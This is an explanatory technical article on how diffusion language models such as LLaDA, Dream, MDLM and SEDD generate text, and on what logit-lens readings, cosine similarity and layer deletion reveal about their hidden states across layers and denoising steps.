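# How diffusion language models compute their outputs across layers and denoising steps

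## How a diffusion language model generates text and what can be inspected

A diffusion language model (DLM) is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly revising a noisy sequence, many positions at a time, until the passage is finished. Most widely used language models are instead autoregressive (AR). They produce one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, from left to right, and each token depends only on the ones before it. In the most common kind of DLM, the noise is a placeholder called the mask token. An answer begins as a row of masks, and the network fills them in over a series of passes, in no fixed order.

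Diffusion language models have only recently been trained at large scale. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch and found it competitive with LLaMA3 8B, an AR model of the same size. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled the method to 100 billion parameters. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor that beats both LLaDA and Dream, another open DLM, on average across benchmarks.

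DLMs and AR models normally share the same layered network design, the transformer, so researchers can also use the inspection tools they built for AR models on DLMs. But a DLM processes the same positions repeatedly, so for the fifth word of an answer, for example, it computes one value per layer in each pass, whereas an AR model computes only one value per layer.

### Masking and training

Masked diffusion starts from a rule for damaging text. Take a clean sequence $x_0$ of $L$ tokens and a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1. The rule treats each token separately: with probability $t$ it puts the mask token M in the token's place, and otherwise it leaves the token alone. If $x_t^i$ stands for whatever occupies position $i$ after the damage, the rule that Nie and colleagues use comes to

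$$\Pr(x_t^i = \mathrm{M}) = t, \qquad \Pr(x_t^i = x_0^i) = 1 - t$$

At $t=0$ the text is intact, at $t=1$ every position holds a mask, and at $t=0.3$ about three tokens in ten have gone.

Each round of training draws a text and a random $t$, damages the text at that level, and has the network guess the originals. The loss counts only the masked positions:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in S}\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\Big]$$

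Here $p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the correct token at position $i$ given the masked sequence $x_t$. $S$ is the set of masked positions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, noise levels and random maskings. A sequence at noise level $t$ has about $tL$ masks, so the factor $1/t$ keeps lightly masked sequences from counting less than heavily masked ones. This loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which is why a network trained this way can generate whole passages. Older masked models such as BERT trained with a fixed share of tokens masked, but a DLM trains at every share, so the same weights have to handle both a fully masked answer and a sentence with one word missing.

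LLaDA does not receive $t$ as an input. The correct probabilities for a masked token depend only on which tokens are visible, and once the network has those, the number $t$ adds nothing. (Some other DLMs do receive it, which affects how researchers have to read their layers.)

### The generation loop

Generation reverses the corruption process. The user picks an answer length and a number of denoising steps. Each denoising step is one full pass through the network followed by an update of the sequence. The prompt stays visible throughout. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position at once. The sampler, the routine wrapped around the network, then keeps some of those predictions and masks the rest again. To move from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, it masks a fraction $s/t$ of the predictions on average, so that the number of masks falls at the rate the corruption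 rule implies.

The version of the sampler that follows the mathematics most closely chooses at random which predictions to remask. In practice, the sampler usually remasks the ones with the lowest probability, a policy called low-confidence remasking. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Nie and colleagues measured 52.3% accuracy for the base version of LLaDA with random remasking and 64.7% with low-confidence remasking.

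Suppose a prompt asks where penguins live, the answer has six positions, and the sampler runs for three steps. The noise level falls from 1 to 2/3 to 1/3 to 0, so the sampler keeps two predictions per step. The table traces this example. Its confidences are made up, each token is a whole word, and an empty box stands for a mask.

| Step | Answer before | Predictions at masked positions | Answer after |
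|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | Penguins (0.96), live (0.91), in (0.62), the (0.58), South (0.34), hemisphere (0.41) | Penguins live □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | Penguins live □ □ □ □ | in (0.93), the (0.84), South (0.47), hemisphere (0.88) | Penguins live in □ □ hemisphere |
| 3 | Penguins live in □ □ hemisphere | the (0.99), southern (0.96) | Penguins live in the southern hemisphere |

In the first two steps, the best guesses for the last two positions, "South" and "hemisphere", do not fit together. This can happen because the predictions within a step are conditionally independent given the current sequence, as *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) states. Each position gets its own probabilities, which do not depend on which tokens the sampler will pick elsewhere in that step. Once "hemisphere" is visible, the next pass can take it into account, and the best guess for the fifth position changes to "southern".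 Particular word choices therefore have to come into agreement across steps, which is presumably part of why Nie and colleagues saw accuracy improve as they raised the number of steps towards the number of tokens.

In the standard samplers, remasking applies only to predictions from the current step. The term is slightly misleading, because the sampler cannot mask a word again once it has become visible in an earlier step. A wrong word that becomes visible early stays in the text, and later words are predicted with it as context. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, built this rule into their model, MDLM, by copying every visible token through unchanged. They also set the score of the mask token to minus infinity, so that the network can never predict a mask.

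### One pass through the network

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, write out what happens inside a single step. An embedding table first turns each token of the current sequence, masks included, into a vector. Every mask gets the same vector, so the masked positions start out identical. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. If $H^\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, the next layer computes

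$$A^{\ell+1} = H^{\ell} + \mathrm{SA}\big(\mathcal{N}(H^{\ell})\big), \qquad H^{\ell+1} = A^{\ell+1} + \mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathcal{N}(A^{\ell+1})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a normalization that rescales each vector, SA is self-attention and FFN is a feed-forward network. (Each layer has its own weights for all of these.) The vector for one position after one layer is that position's hidden state.

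Self-attention assigns each position weights over all positions, including itself, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to that position's vector. The feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately, so information passes between positions only through attention. AR models block attention to later positions with a causal mask, which is unrelated to the mask token. LLaDA has no causal mask, so its attention is bidirectional. In the example above, the fifth position can draw on "hemisphere" to its right.

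As the plus signs in the equations show, each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, rather than replacing it. After the last layer, the model normalizes the result once more and applies the unembedding, a matrix that turns the hidden state into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary (126,464 tokens in LLaDA). A softmax converts the scores into the probabilities that the sampler uses. Because every layer adds to the same sum, the logit lens can apply this final readout to an intermediate layer and may get a sensible result.

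### Layer, step and position

Each hidden state in a diffusion language model belongs to a particular layer, denoising step and position. Researchers can vary one of these while holding the other two fixed. Varying the layer shows how a prediction forms within one forward pass. Varying the step shows how the computation at a given layer and position changes as more text becomes visible. Varying the position lets researchers compare masked positions with visible ones.

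For most of their diagnostics, Zhong and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA with 128 answer tokens and 64 steps. They count the embedding output as layer 0, so with the model's 32 layers, one answer has 33 × 64 × 128 = 270,336 hidden states, excluding those for the prompt. An AR model of the same depth has 4,224 for an answer of that length. In an AR model, later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so the software stores the attention vectors of finished positions and reuses them. LLaDA cannot use this kind of storage because a newly revealed token can change the hidden states on both sides of it.

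Ordinary masked models carry only the tokens from one step to the next. As Zhong and colleagues stress, the sampler discards every hidden state after updating the sequence, and the next pass starts again from the embedding table. The sampler also discards rejected predictions, so in the penguin example the second pass has no record that the first one favoured "South". When hidden states look alike at consecutive steps, it is because the network received nearly the same sequence and recomputed similar values, so the similarity is not evidence of memory carried between steps.

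### The models that researchers inspect

Interpretability research on DLMs has focused on a few older open models, though newer DLMs exist. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compares its study with four concurrent ones, and all five draw on the same four models: LLaDA, Dream, MDLM and SEDD.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Hidden-state width | Origin | Training loss | Noise level as input |
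|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | Trained from scratch | Masked positions | No |
| Dream | 7 billion | 28 | 3,584 | Adapted from Qwen2.5 | Masked positions, shifted readout | No |
| MDLM | 124 million | 12 | 768 | Trained on OpenWebText | Masked positions | Yes, in the version Zhou and colleagues inspect |
| SEDD | 124 million | 12 | 768 | Trained on OpenWebText | Score entropy | Yes |

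In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an AR model, and continued training on 580 billion tokens with a masked loss that gives more weight to masked tokens with visible tokens close by. An AR model learns to use the hidden state at position $i$ to predict the token at position $i+1$, and they kept that arrangement to preserve what the weights already encoded. In LLaDA, by contrast, the hidden state at a masked position predicts the token at that same position. Anyone reading Dream's layers has to allow for the shift, or they will compare each prediction with the wrong token. Differences between Dream and LLaDA could also come from Dream's AR training and have little to do with diffusion.

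MDLM and SEDD are far smaller, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They are useful to compare because they share an architecture and training data but differ in their loss. *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (Lou, Meng and Ermon, 2023) introduced SEDD. SEDD's network estimates probability ratios instead of directly predicting the original token. Each ratio is how much more or less probable the noisy sequence would become if a given token replaced the one at a given position. The score-entropy loss trains these estimates. Lou and colleagues built one version that corrupts text with masks and another that corrupts it with random tokens.

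Both small models take the noise level as an input and use it to adjust their normalizations. The same hidden state can then yield different predictions at different noise levels, so a researcher reading an intermediate layer needs to supply the right level. Sahoo and colleagues trained MDLM with and without this input, and the two versions fitted held-out text about equally well. Even so, results for one version may not apply to the other.

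*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies DiffusionGemma, which is adapted from Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 26B A4B. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens, whereas the other models start from masks. It passes both the tokens and a self-conditioning signal from each denoising step to the next.

### Blocks, and what a step number means

The loop described so far lets the sampler fill any position at any time. With the instruction-tuned LLaDA, low-confidence remasking, which keeps the most confident predictions, then fills the answer with end-of-text tokens. The training data padded short answers with these tokens, so the network learned to predict them very readily. Accuracy on GSM8K was 72.0% with random remasking but 12.9% with low-confidence remasking. Nie and colleagues fixed this by dividing the answer into blocks, finishing each block before starting the next, and applying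 low-confidence remasking only inside the current block. With blocks of 32 tokens, accuracy was 73.8%. The base model, which was trained without this padding, scored 64.4% with blocks and 64.7% without.

When the sampler works in blocks, the step number also indicates which positions have been filled. Zhong and colleagues used blocks of 32 tokens in their 128-token, 64-step runs. With the steps split evenly, each block takes 16 steps and the sampler reveals two tokens per step. At step 32, the first 64 positions are all visible and the last 64 are all masked. Without blocks, 64 tokens would also be visible at step 32, but they would be scattered across the positions where the network was most confident. The final position could then receive its token at step 3, for example, whereas with blocks it cannot receive one before step 49. If a study finds that late positions settle late, the sampler's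 block order could therefore be the cause.

Settings vary between benchmarks even for a single model. Nie and colleagues gave LLaDA 256 answer tokens and 256 steps on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. On GSM8K they used blocks of 8 tokens, which comes close to writing from left to right. On MATH they used one block of 256, which puts no constraint on the order in which the model fills in tokens.

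MDLM's standard sampler decides at random, position by position, whether to reveal a token, so the number of new tokens varies from step to step. With many steps, some reveal nothing, and the next pass receives the same sequence. When Zhou and colleagues traced how predictions form, they used 128 steps for MDLM, 256 for SEDD and 64 each for Dream and LLaDA. Step 50 is most of the way through a run in Dream and LLaDA but only about a fifth of the way through in SEDD. Converting steps to a percentage of the run removes that mismatch, but two models at the same percentage can still differ in which positions are visible, and the network bases its predictions on the visible tokens.

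## Reading each layer's prediction at each denoising step

The logit lens applies a model's unembedding after every layer instead of only after the last. Each reading is the token the network would output if the pass stopped there. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method for GPT-2, an early AR model. In a DLM, repeating the reading at each denoising step produces a grid of predictions, with layers on one axis and steps on the other.

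### The lens in autoregressive models

For current AR models, Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, writes the lens in a form equivalent to

$$p^{\ell}(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathcal{N}(h_i^{\ell})\big)$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{N}$ is the model's final normalization and $W_U$ is the unembedding. At the last layer this is simply the model's output. At earlier layers it is an approximation, because training never required those hidden states to make sense to the final readout.

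The approximation's success is a little surprising, because a network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and still compute the same final answer. The lens would then produce nonsense until the last layer. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Vectors in the residual stream tend to stay in the same format unless training leads the network to change it, and training penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason depends on the order in which a model writes its words, so there was some reason to expect the lens to work on DLMs too.

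In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the early predictions were usually wrong but often sensible. After the words "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers favoured "enormous" and "massive". By the middle of the network, the final prediction was usually already among the top few candidates. In one exception, a phrase repeated almost word for word, so the next word clearly had to be "plasma", but "plasma" ranked first only in the last layers.

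The lens also works much better on some AR models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction is often the input token, which is rarely a plausible next word. So when the lens fails on a DLM, diffusion may not be the cause.

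Implementations also differ, mostly in how they treat the final normalization. Two lens readings of the same model can rank different tokens first just because one leaves it out. Rescaling the whole vector would not affect the ranking, but normalization usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can.

### Adapting the lens to masked text

LLaDA predicts each masked token from the hidden state at that token's own position, so at step $s$ the lens reading for position $i$ is

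$$\hat{y}_{s,i}^{\ell} = \arg\max_{v \neq \mathrm{M}} \big[W_U\,\mathcal{N}(h_{s,i}^{\ell})\big]_v$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary except the mask token M. Zhong and colleagues exclude the mask for their readings of LLaDA. At a masked position, some of the mask's embedding may still be present in the residual stream several layers later. The lens could then return the mask token, much as it returns the input token in BLOOM.

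For Dream, with its shifted readout, the reading for position $i$ comes from the hidden state at position $i-1$.

For MDLM, the lens also has to include the adjustment that the noise level $t$ makes to the final normalization. In the usual form of this design, the network computes a scale and a shift for each coordinate from $t$, and the lens becomes

$$\hat{y}_{s,i}^{\ell} = \arg\max_{v} \Big[W_U\big((1+\gamma(t)) \odot \mathcal{N}(h_{s,i}^{\ell}) + \beta(t)\big)\Big]_v$$

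where $\gamma(t)$ and $\beta(t)$ are the learned scale and shift and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Zhou and colleagues call this the conditioned lens, and they call the plain product of unembedding and hidden state the raw lens. LLaDA and Dream receive no noise level, which Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, describe as the normal case for DLMs, so their readings do not need one.

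Finally, a reading needs something to be compared with. An open-ended prompt has no single right continuation, so researchers usually take the text that the model itself ends up writing. Agreement is then the share of positions where the reading matches that text:

$$A_s^{\ell} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{s,i}^{\ell} = x_i^{\text{final}}\big]$$

Here $L$ is the number of positions, $x_i^{\text{final}}$ is the token at position $i$ in the finished text, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. High agreement means the reading closely matches the finished text, which may still be wrong.

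### One pass through LLaDA

Suppose the base version of LLaDA receives "The quick brown fox jumps" followed by eight masks, and runs for a single pass. The last layer's top predictions for the masks are "over", "the", "lazy", "dog" and a full stop, followed by two underscores and "jumps". The model completes the familiar sentence correctly in one step, and the last three predictions are meaningless because the rest of the sentence fills only five of the eight positions.

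At layer 5, the lens returns nothing of the kind:

| Positions | Input | Reading at layer 5 | Reading at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The quick brown fox jumps | paralleled, awaited, funnels, gfx, tesy | _, quick, brown, fox, jumps |
| 6–13 | eight masks | awaited, awaited, then "blockList" six times | over, the, lazy, dog, ., _, _, jumps |

Coherent and reasonably confident words appear only from about layer 25 of 32, and the correct ones only at the very end. The masked positions barely differ from one another at layer 5, which is not surprising given that they all start from the same vector. (The underscore in place of "The" does no harm, because the sampler ignores predictions for visible words.)

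AR models can also form their predictions late, so DLMs may differ from them less than lens pictures of models such as Llama suggest. Those pictures often show confident predictions well before the last layers. Devoto's *LogitLens from scratch with Hugging Face Transformers* gives a rough check by applying the lens to the same sentence in Phi-1.5, a small AR model with 24 layers. After "The quick brown fox jumps", the readings are word fragments in the early layers, "into" from layer 12 to layer 16, and "over" from layer 17 onwards. After "lazy", the reading is "poor" from layer 8 to layer 17 and changes to "dog" at layer 18.

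Phi-1.5's final words therefore appear 70% to 75% of the way through the network, which is earlier than in LLaDA but still fairly late. Wang describes something similar in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers like LLaDA. For a prompt about the capital of France, the exact word settles between layers 20 and 30. Phi-1.5 and LLaDA differ more clearly in what the lens returns before the final words appear. Phi-1.5's middle layers yield plausible fragments of English, such as "the lazy poor", whereas LLaDA's yield programming jargon.

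Even this comparison is inexact, because LLaDA had to fill eight unknown positions at once, while Phi-1.5 predicted one token after each stretch of known text. Devoto also left out the final normalization for Phi-1.5, while the LLaDA readings include it. The first denoising step is also the hardest for a DLM, since no later word is visible yet. Seeing how the readings change as words appear requires repeating them over a whole run.

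### Agreement across a whole run

Zhou and colleagues did this for 200 samples each from MDLM and SEDD, 100 from Dream and 64 from LLaDA. They present their method as the first logit lens for diffusion models. Reading a single pass, as in the fox example, is nearly the same as using the logit lens on an autoregressive model, so the main addition is repeating the reading at each denoising step. For MDLM, the conditioned lens gave the following agreement with the final text.

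| MDLM layer | First step | Halfway | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 6th | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 9th | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 12th (last) | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

At the first step, agreement does not rise after the sixth layer. MDLM writes without a prompt, so the network's input is all masks and carries no information about which text the sampler's random choices will produce. The 3.6% agreement is probably about what predicting the same common token at every position would give. From halfway through denoising, agreement rises with each of the deeper layers in the table. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a gradual diagonal pattern, in which a good prediction needs both more layers and more steps.

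On MDLM, the raw lens never exceeds about 8% agreement, while the conditioned lens reaches 87%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MDLM's hidden states are essentially unreadable without the noise level. The raw lens does give useless readings on MDLM, but the comparison seems to change two things at once. By their formula, the raw lens skips the output normalization, while the conditioned lens applies the whole output layer and supplies the right noise level. A cleaner test would keep the output layer and give it the wrong noise level.

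Taking the noise level as an input does not by itself make hidden states unreadable. SEDD also takes it as an input, yet its raw readings reach 72% agreement and its conditioned readings 86%. Since MDLM and SEDD differ mainly in their training loss, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the loss affects how readable the hidden states are. With only one model for each loss, this is little more than a reasonable guess.

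### Masked and visible positions

Agreement over all positions has a weakness that matters a good deal for reading these numbers: it includes tokens the network can already see. If $m_s$ is the share of positions still masked at step $s$, then

$$A_s^{\ell} = m_s\,A_s^{\ell,\text{masked}} + (1-m_s)\,A_s^{\ell,\text{visible}}$$

If a model's readings were right at 20% of masked positions and 90% of visible ones at every step, its overall agreement would climb from 20% to 90% over the run because masks disappear, even though it would get no better at predicting hidden words.

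MDLM's table must contain some of this effect. At the last step, almost all positions are visible, and the last layer agrees with 86.9% of the text. Halfway through the run, about half the positions should be visible. If these agree at roughly the same rate, they supply about 43 of the 60.1 percentage points of agreement at that step, and the masked positions would agree only about a third of the time.

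Zhou and colleagues report masked and unmasked positions separately for MDLM. At the last layer, agreement at masked positions rises from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the final step, so not all of the improvement is trivial. This rise is also unlikely to come from the sampler leaving easy positions until last, because MDLM's sampler chooses at random which positions to reveal.

They interpret the rise as a sign that the model progressively plans the tokens it has yet to write. At the last layer, however, the conditioned lens is the network's ordinary output, which should improve in any working DLM as more context becomes visible. Evidence of planning would have to come from readings that match a token long before the sampler writes it, and preferably match it better than the visible context alone can explain.

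Their claim that agreement at visible positions exceeds 80% from the sixth layer onwards is also hard to reconcile with the table. At the last step, when nearly everything is visible, the sixth layer agrees with only 54.9% of the text. Perhaps the 80% refers to an earlier part of the run.

At visible positions in Dream, agreement peaks at 97.6% halfway through the 64 steps, then falls to 66.4% at the end. The entropy of Dream's predictions, which measures their uncertainty, falls and then rises. Zhou and colleagues argue that nearly complete text is unlike what Dream saw in training. That may be right, but masked training does include lightly masked text. It does not penalize the model for mispredicting visible tokens at any noise level. The standard sampler does not use the model's predictions at visible positions, so the drop in agreement does not necessarily make Dream's writing worse.

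For LLaDA, Zhong and colleagues applied the final normalization and unembedding to each layer's output on the first ten test problems of GSM8K, and measured masked and visible positions separately. Accuracy at predicting the final tokens was low in early layers and much higher in late ones. It rose with depth at both kinds of position and was higher at visible ones. The rise at masked positions is more informative because the network cannot simply copy those tokens from its input.

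Comparing layers within a step also keeps the set of masked positions fixed, whereas that set changes between steps. LLaDA's sampler reveals the most confident predictions first, so the positions still masked in the current block at later steps are those where the network's confidence was lowest. A flat curve for masked positions across steps could therefore hide real improvement.

Ten problems is a small sample, though, and the layers were again scored against the model's own text. LLaDA solved seven of the ten in that run, and on the other three, a layer scored well by predicting a solution that ended in the wrong answer.

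### Gradual and abrupt formation

In the two larger models, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that readings agree poorly with the final text through most of the network and then improve abruptly, near layer 22 of 28 in Dream and near layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. The highest agreement anywhere in the grid is 93% for Dream and 100% for LLaDA. Zhou and colleagues describe a fundamental split between small models, which form their predictions gradually, and large models, which form them at a sharp boundary.

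The late boundary in LLaDA looks well supported. In the fox example, readable words appear from about layer 25, and Zhong and colleagues found that late layers predict far better than early ones, with the final normalization included in both cases. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared adjacent layers and found that LLaDA's hidden states also change direction most in the last layers.

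The general claim about size is much weaker because it rests on four models that differ in other ways too. The small models also have fewer layers, take the noise level as an input, generate text without prompts and saw far less text in training, and any of these differences could matter. The lenses differed as well, since the gradual pattern in MDLM comes from the conditioned lens and the abrupt pattern in the large models comes from the raw lens. On MDLM, one lens gave 8% and the other 87%.

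Zhou and colleagues may have read only every second layer of Dream and LLaDA. They list 15 layers for Dream and 17 for LLaDA, which are the counts this would give, while the 13 they list for each small model match 12 layers plus the embedding output. If they did skip layers, they could locate a boundary in Dream or LLaDA only to within two layers, and a rise spread over two or three layers would look like a single jump.

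The top token can also change abruptly while the hidden state changes smoothly. Suppose the correct token's score rises by one point per layer, from 0 at the embedding to 32 at the last layer, while a rival's score stays at 25.5. The top token changes only once, at layer 26, even though the score rises steadily. If such switches produce a sharp boundary in an average over many positions, they must happen at around the same depth across those positions. The boundary therefore does show something about the network, but it is compatible with the smooth change between adjacent layers that Zhong and colleagues measured in LLaDA's hidden states. The final token's score or rank at each layer would show more than the top token alone, which is why nostalgebraist plotted ranks for GPT-2.

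Even the difference by depth is smaller than it first seems. Layer 22 in Dream and layer 26 in LLaDA are both about four fifths of the way through the network. In a 12-layer model, the final fifth is little more than two layers, so a sharp late rise is hard to tell from a gradual one. MDLM does differ, since its sixth layer already agrees with 54.9% of the text at the last step, but most of those tokens were visible. A fair comparison would measure agreement only at masked positions, with each model's full output layer applied and the same share of text visible.

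### Whether a stable reading is a correct one

In *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether intermediate readings help tell right predictions from wrong ones, which agreement with the model's own text can't establish. They took 2,000 arithmetic problems with verified worked solutions and masked all the digits of the final answer, along with 4, 8, 16 or 32 digits from earlier in the working. They masked each solution in 16 different ways for each of these four counts, which produced 128,000 partly masked solutions. Each model processed each one in a single pass.

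They then applied the lens to the second half of each network (layers 17 to 32 in LLaDA and 15 to 28 in Dream), accounting for Dream's position shift. For each answer token, they counted how many consecutive layers, ending with the last, gave the same top prediction, and called this count the prediction's persistence. For example, if the last four layers all predict "7" and the layer before them predicts "3", the persistence is 4.

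Predictions that persisted across more layers were more often right, even among predictions with similar final confidence. When Dream's final probability for its top token was between 60% and 70%, 26.5% of predictions that had persisted for at least two layers were wrong, compared with 4.6% of those that had persisted for at least ten. When the final probability was above 95%, persistence made almost no difference because nearly all predictions were right.

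Predictions were also wrong more often when the token's probability had fallen further from its peak in an earlier layer. A token can remain the top prediction from layer 20 to layer 28 while its probability peaks partway through and then falls. Among Dream's predictions with final probabilities between 60% and 90%, those that had been on top for only two layers were wrong 14.2% of the time when the fall was small and 46.4% of the time when it was large. For those that had been on top for nine or more layers, the error rates were 1.8% and 6.9%.

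These results show that intermediate readings can contain information missing from the final output, which agreement with that output alone could not show. They also suggest that the boundary may not be sharp. In Dream, a prediction that persists for ten layers already ranks first at layer 19, before the boundary near layer 22. Digits in an arithmetic answer may well become readable earlier than ordinary words, though, because there are only ten to choose from.

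He and colleagues then built a sampler on this finding, but the gains from persistence were modest. Their baseline sampler works in blocks of 32 tokens and accepts every prediction with at least 90% confidence. With it, LLaDA solved 43.3% of HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, and needed 44 passes per task. When they also accepted less confident predictions that had persisted across layers, the number of passes fell to 29, but LLaDA solved only 31.1%. Adding a penalty for predictions that had lost probability raised this to 41.5%, with 41 passes. A stable prediction is therefore useful but imperfect evidence that a token is correct, and it misleads most when the token's probability is already falling.

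### What an unreadable layer may contain

The hidden states may already contain relevant information when the lens returns "blockList" six times. In the fox example, the position that holds the visible word "quick" reads as "awaited" at layer 5 but as "quick" at the last layer. The later layers work only from the hidden states that layer 5 passes on, so those states must still contain the word in some form. The lens doesn't show it because the word is not yet in a format that the unembedding can decode.

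LLaDA's middle layers could recognize the well-known sentence about the fox but represent it in a form the lens cannot read. The model would then convert it into particular words only near the end. Alternatively, LLaDA could do most of this computation in the last seven layers. The lens readings look the same in both cases. Bidirectional attention may make the middle layers harder to read by mixing information from so many positions, but the readings alone cannot test this.

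Layers where the lens's output is unreadable still contain information. Devoto cautions that linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states, often detect content earlier than the lens does. In Dream, Zhou and colleagues used a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones with 97.6% accuracy at layer 13, well before the lens's output becomes readable. This evidence is limited because a probe on layer 0 already reached 88.5%, and the general sentiment of a text differs from the identity of a missing word.

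Even readable predictions need careful interpretation. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the lens is correlational. If "lazy" ranks first at layer 28, that does not establish that the final prediction depends on it. A researcher would have to test this by changing the hidden state at that layer and checking whether the output changes.

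For AR models, one remedy for poor readability is the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer and applies it before the unembedding. This would be harder for a DLM, because the correction would have to work on sequences with any share of masks, and in a model like MDLM it would probably need the noise level as an input. The results would also be harder to interpret, because a trained correction can learn to make predictions of its own. The plain lens adds no trained parts, so when it returns the right word at a masked position, the word was already in a form that the model's output layer could use.

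## How hidden states change from layer to layer

The logit lens shows only what the unembedding can decode. Comparing hidden states with one another requires no decoding, so it works even in layers where the lens returns gibberish. Most of this work on DLMs measures how far each layer moves the hidden state or deletes layers to see whether the model still works without them.

### Measuring what a layer does

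The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For the hidden state $h^\ell$ at one position after layer $\ell$, the similarity between adjacent layers is

$$\mathrm{sim}^{\ell} = \frac{h^{\ell} \cdot h^{\ell+1}}{\|h^{\ell}\|\,\|h^{\ell+1}\|}$$

where $\|h\|$ is the length of the vector. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Researchers average it over positions and texts. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a layer that doubled every coordinate would still score 1. For this reason Zhong and colleagues also compute the relative update size,

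$$r^{\ell} = \frac{\|h^{\ell+1} - h^{\ell}\|}{\|h^{\ell}\|}$$

which is the length of what the layer adds, as a share of the length of what it received.

A layer can change a hidden state considerably even when the cosine similarity between its input and output is high. If the similarity is $c$, the layer added a vector at least $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long as its input. At 0.93, the input and output are about 22 degrees apart, and the added vector is at least 37% as long as the input. At 0.99, it is at least 14% as long.

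Deleting a layer is a more direct test. The researcher replaces the layer with the identity, so that $h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell}$ and the model loses only what that layer would have added to the residual stream. (Papers often call a layer a "block", a separate use of the word from the sampler's blocks of tokens.) If the answers get no worse, the model didn't need the addition. If they do get worse, the result is harder to interpret, because later layers may fail only because their input is unlike any they received in training.

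### Removing layers from LLaDA

Zhong and colleagues applied these methods to LLaDA on the same ten GSM8K problems as in their lens readings. Across all 64 denoising steps, the mean similarity between adjacent layers was 0.930, and it was mostly above 0.90 in the middle of the network. The first layer was the one clear exception because it changes the embeddings much more. The curves were similar on two other arithmetic benchmarks and in the base version of LLaDA. Similarity fell gradually as the distance between layers grew.

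They then removed layers and let the model solve the same ten problems.

| Layers removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0% |
| One, averaged over choices of layer | 60.9% |
| Two in a row, averaged | 48.8% |
| Four in a row, averaged | 28.8% |
| Layers 1–4 | 0% |
| Layers 15–18 | 30% |
| Layers 29–32 | 10% |

Removing eight layers in a row left the model unable to do the task. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the work is spread over many layers rather than concentrated in a single middle layer, but that the layers are not redundant.

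Each of the ten problems counts for ten percentage points, so the gap between layers 15–18 and layers 29–32 is two problems, which is too small to rank the middle of the network against the end. The averages are more reliable, although every run uses the same ten problems. The 60.9% figure matches 195 correct answers out of 320, which is consistent with removing each of the 32 layers in turn.

The averages also fall faster than they would if each layer's removal reduced accuracy independently. Removing one layer keeps 87% of the original accuracy. Four independent losses of that size would leave an accuracy of about 40%, but the measured accuracy after removing four layers is 28.8%. Neighbouring layers seem able to partly compensate for a missing layer, and removing several in a row also removes the layers that could compensate.

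Zhong and colleagues also removed only the self-attention or only the feed-forward network from one layer at a time. The damage was again spread widely, but removing the first layer's self-attention did far more harm than most other removals. This makes sense because masked positions first receive information about their surroundings through that self-attention. Some of the collapse after removing layers 1 to 4 may therefore come from losing layer 1 alone.

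### Skipping layers in LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5

Goel and colleagues used the same kind of deletion to compare LLaDA, Dream, and Qwen2.5-7B, the AR model that Dream started from. They ranked layers by adjacent similarity and skipped the most similar ones, reasoning that these change the hidden state least, but they never skipped two layers in a row. They tested the models on GSM8K, HumanEval, MBPP (another set of Python tasks), and 500 problems from MATH.

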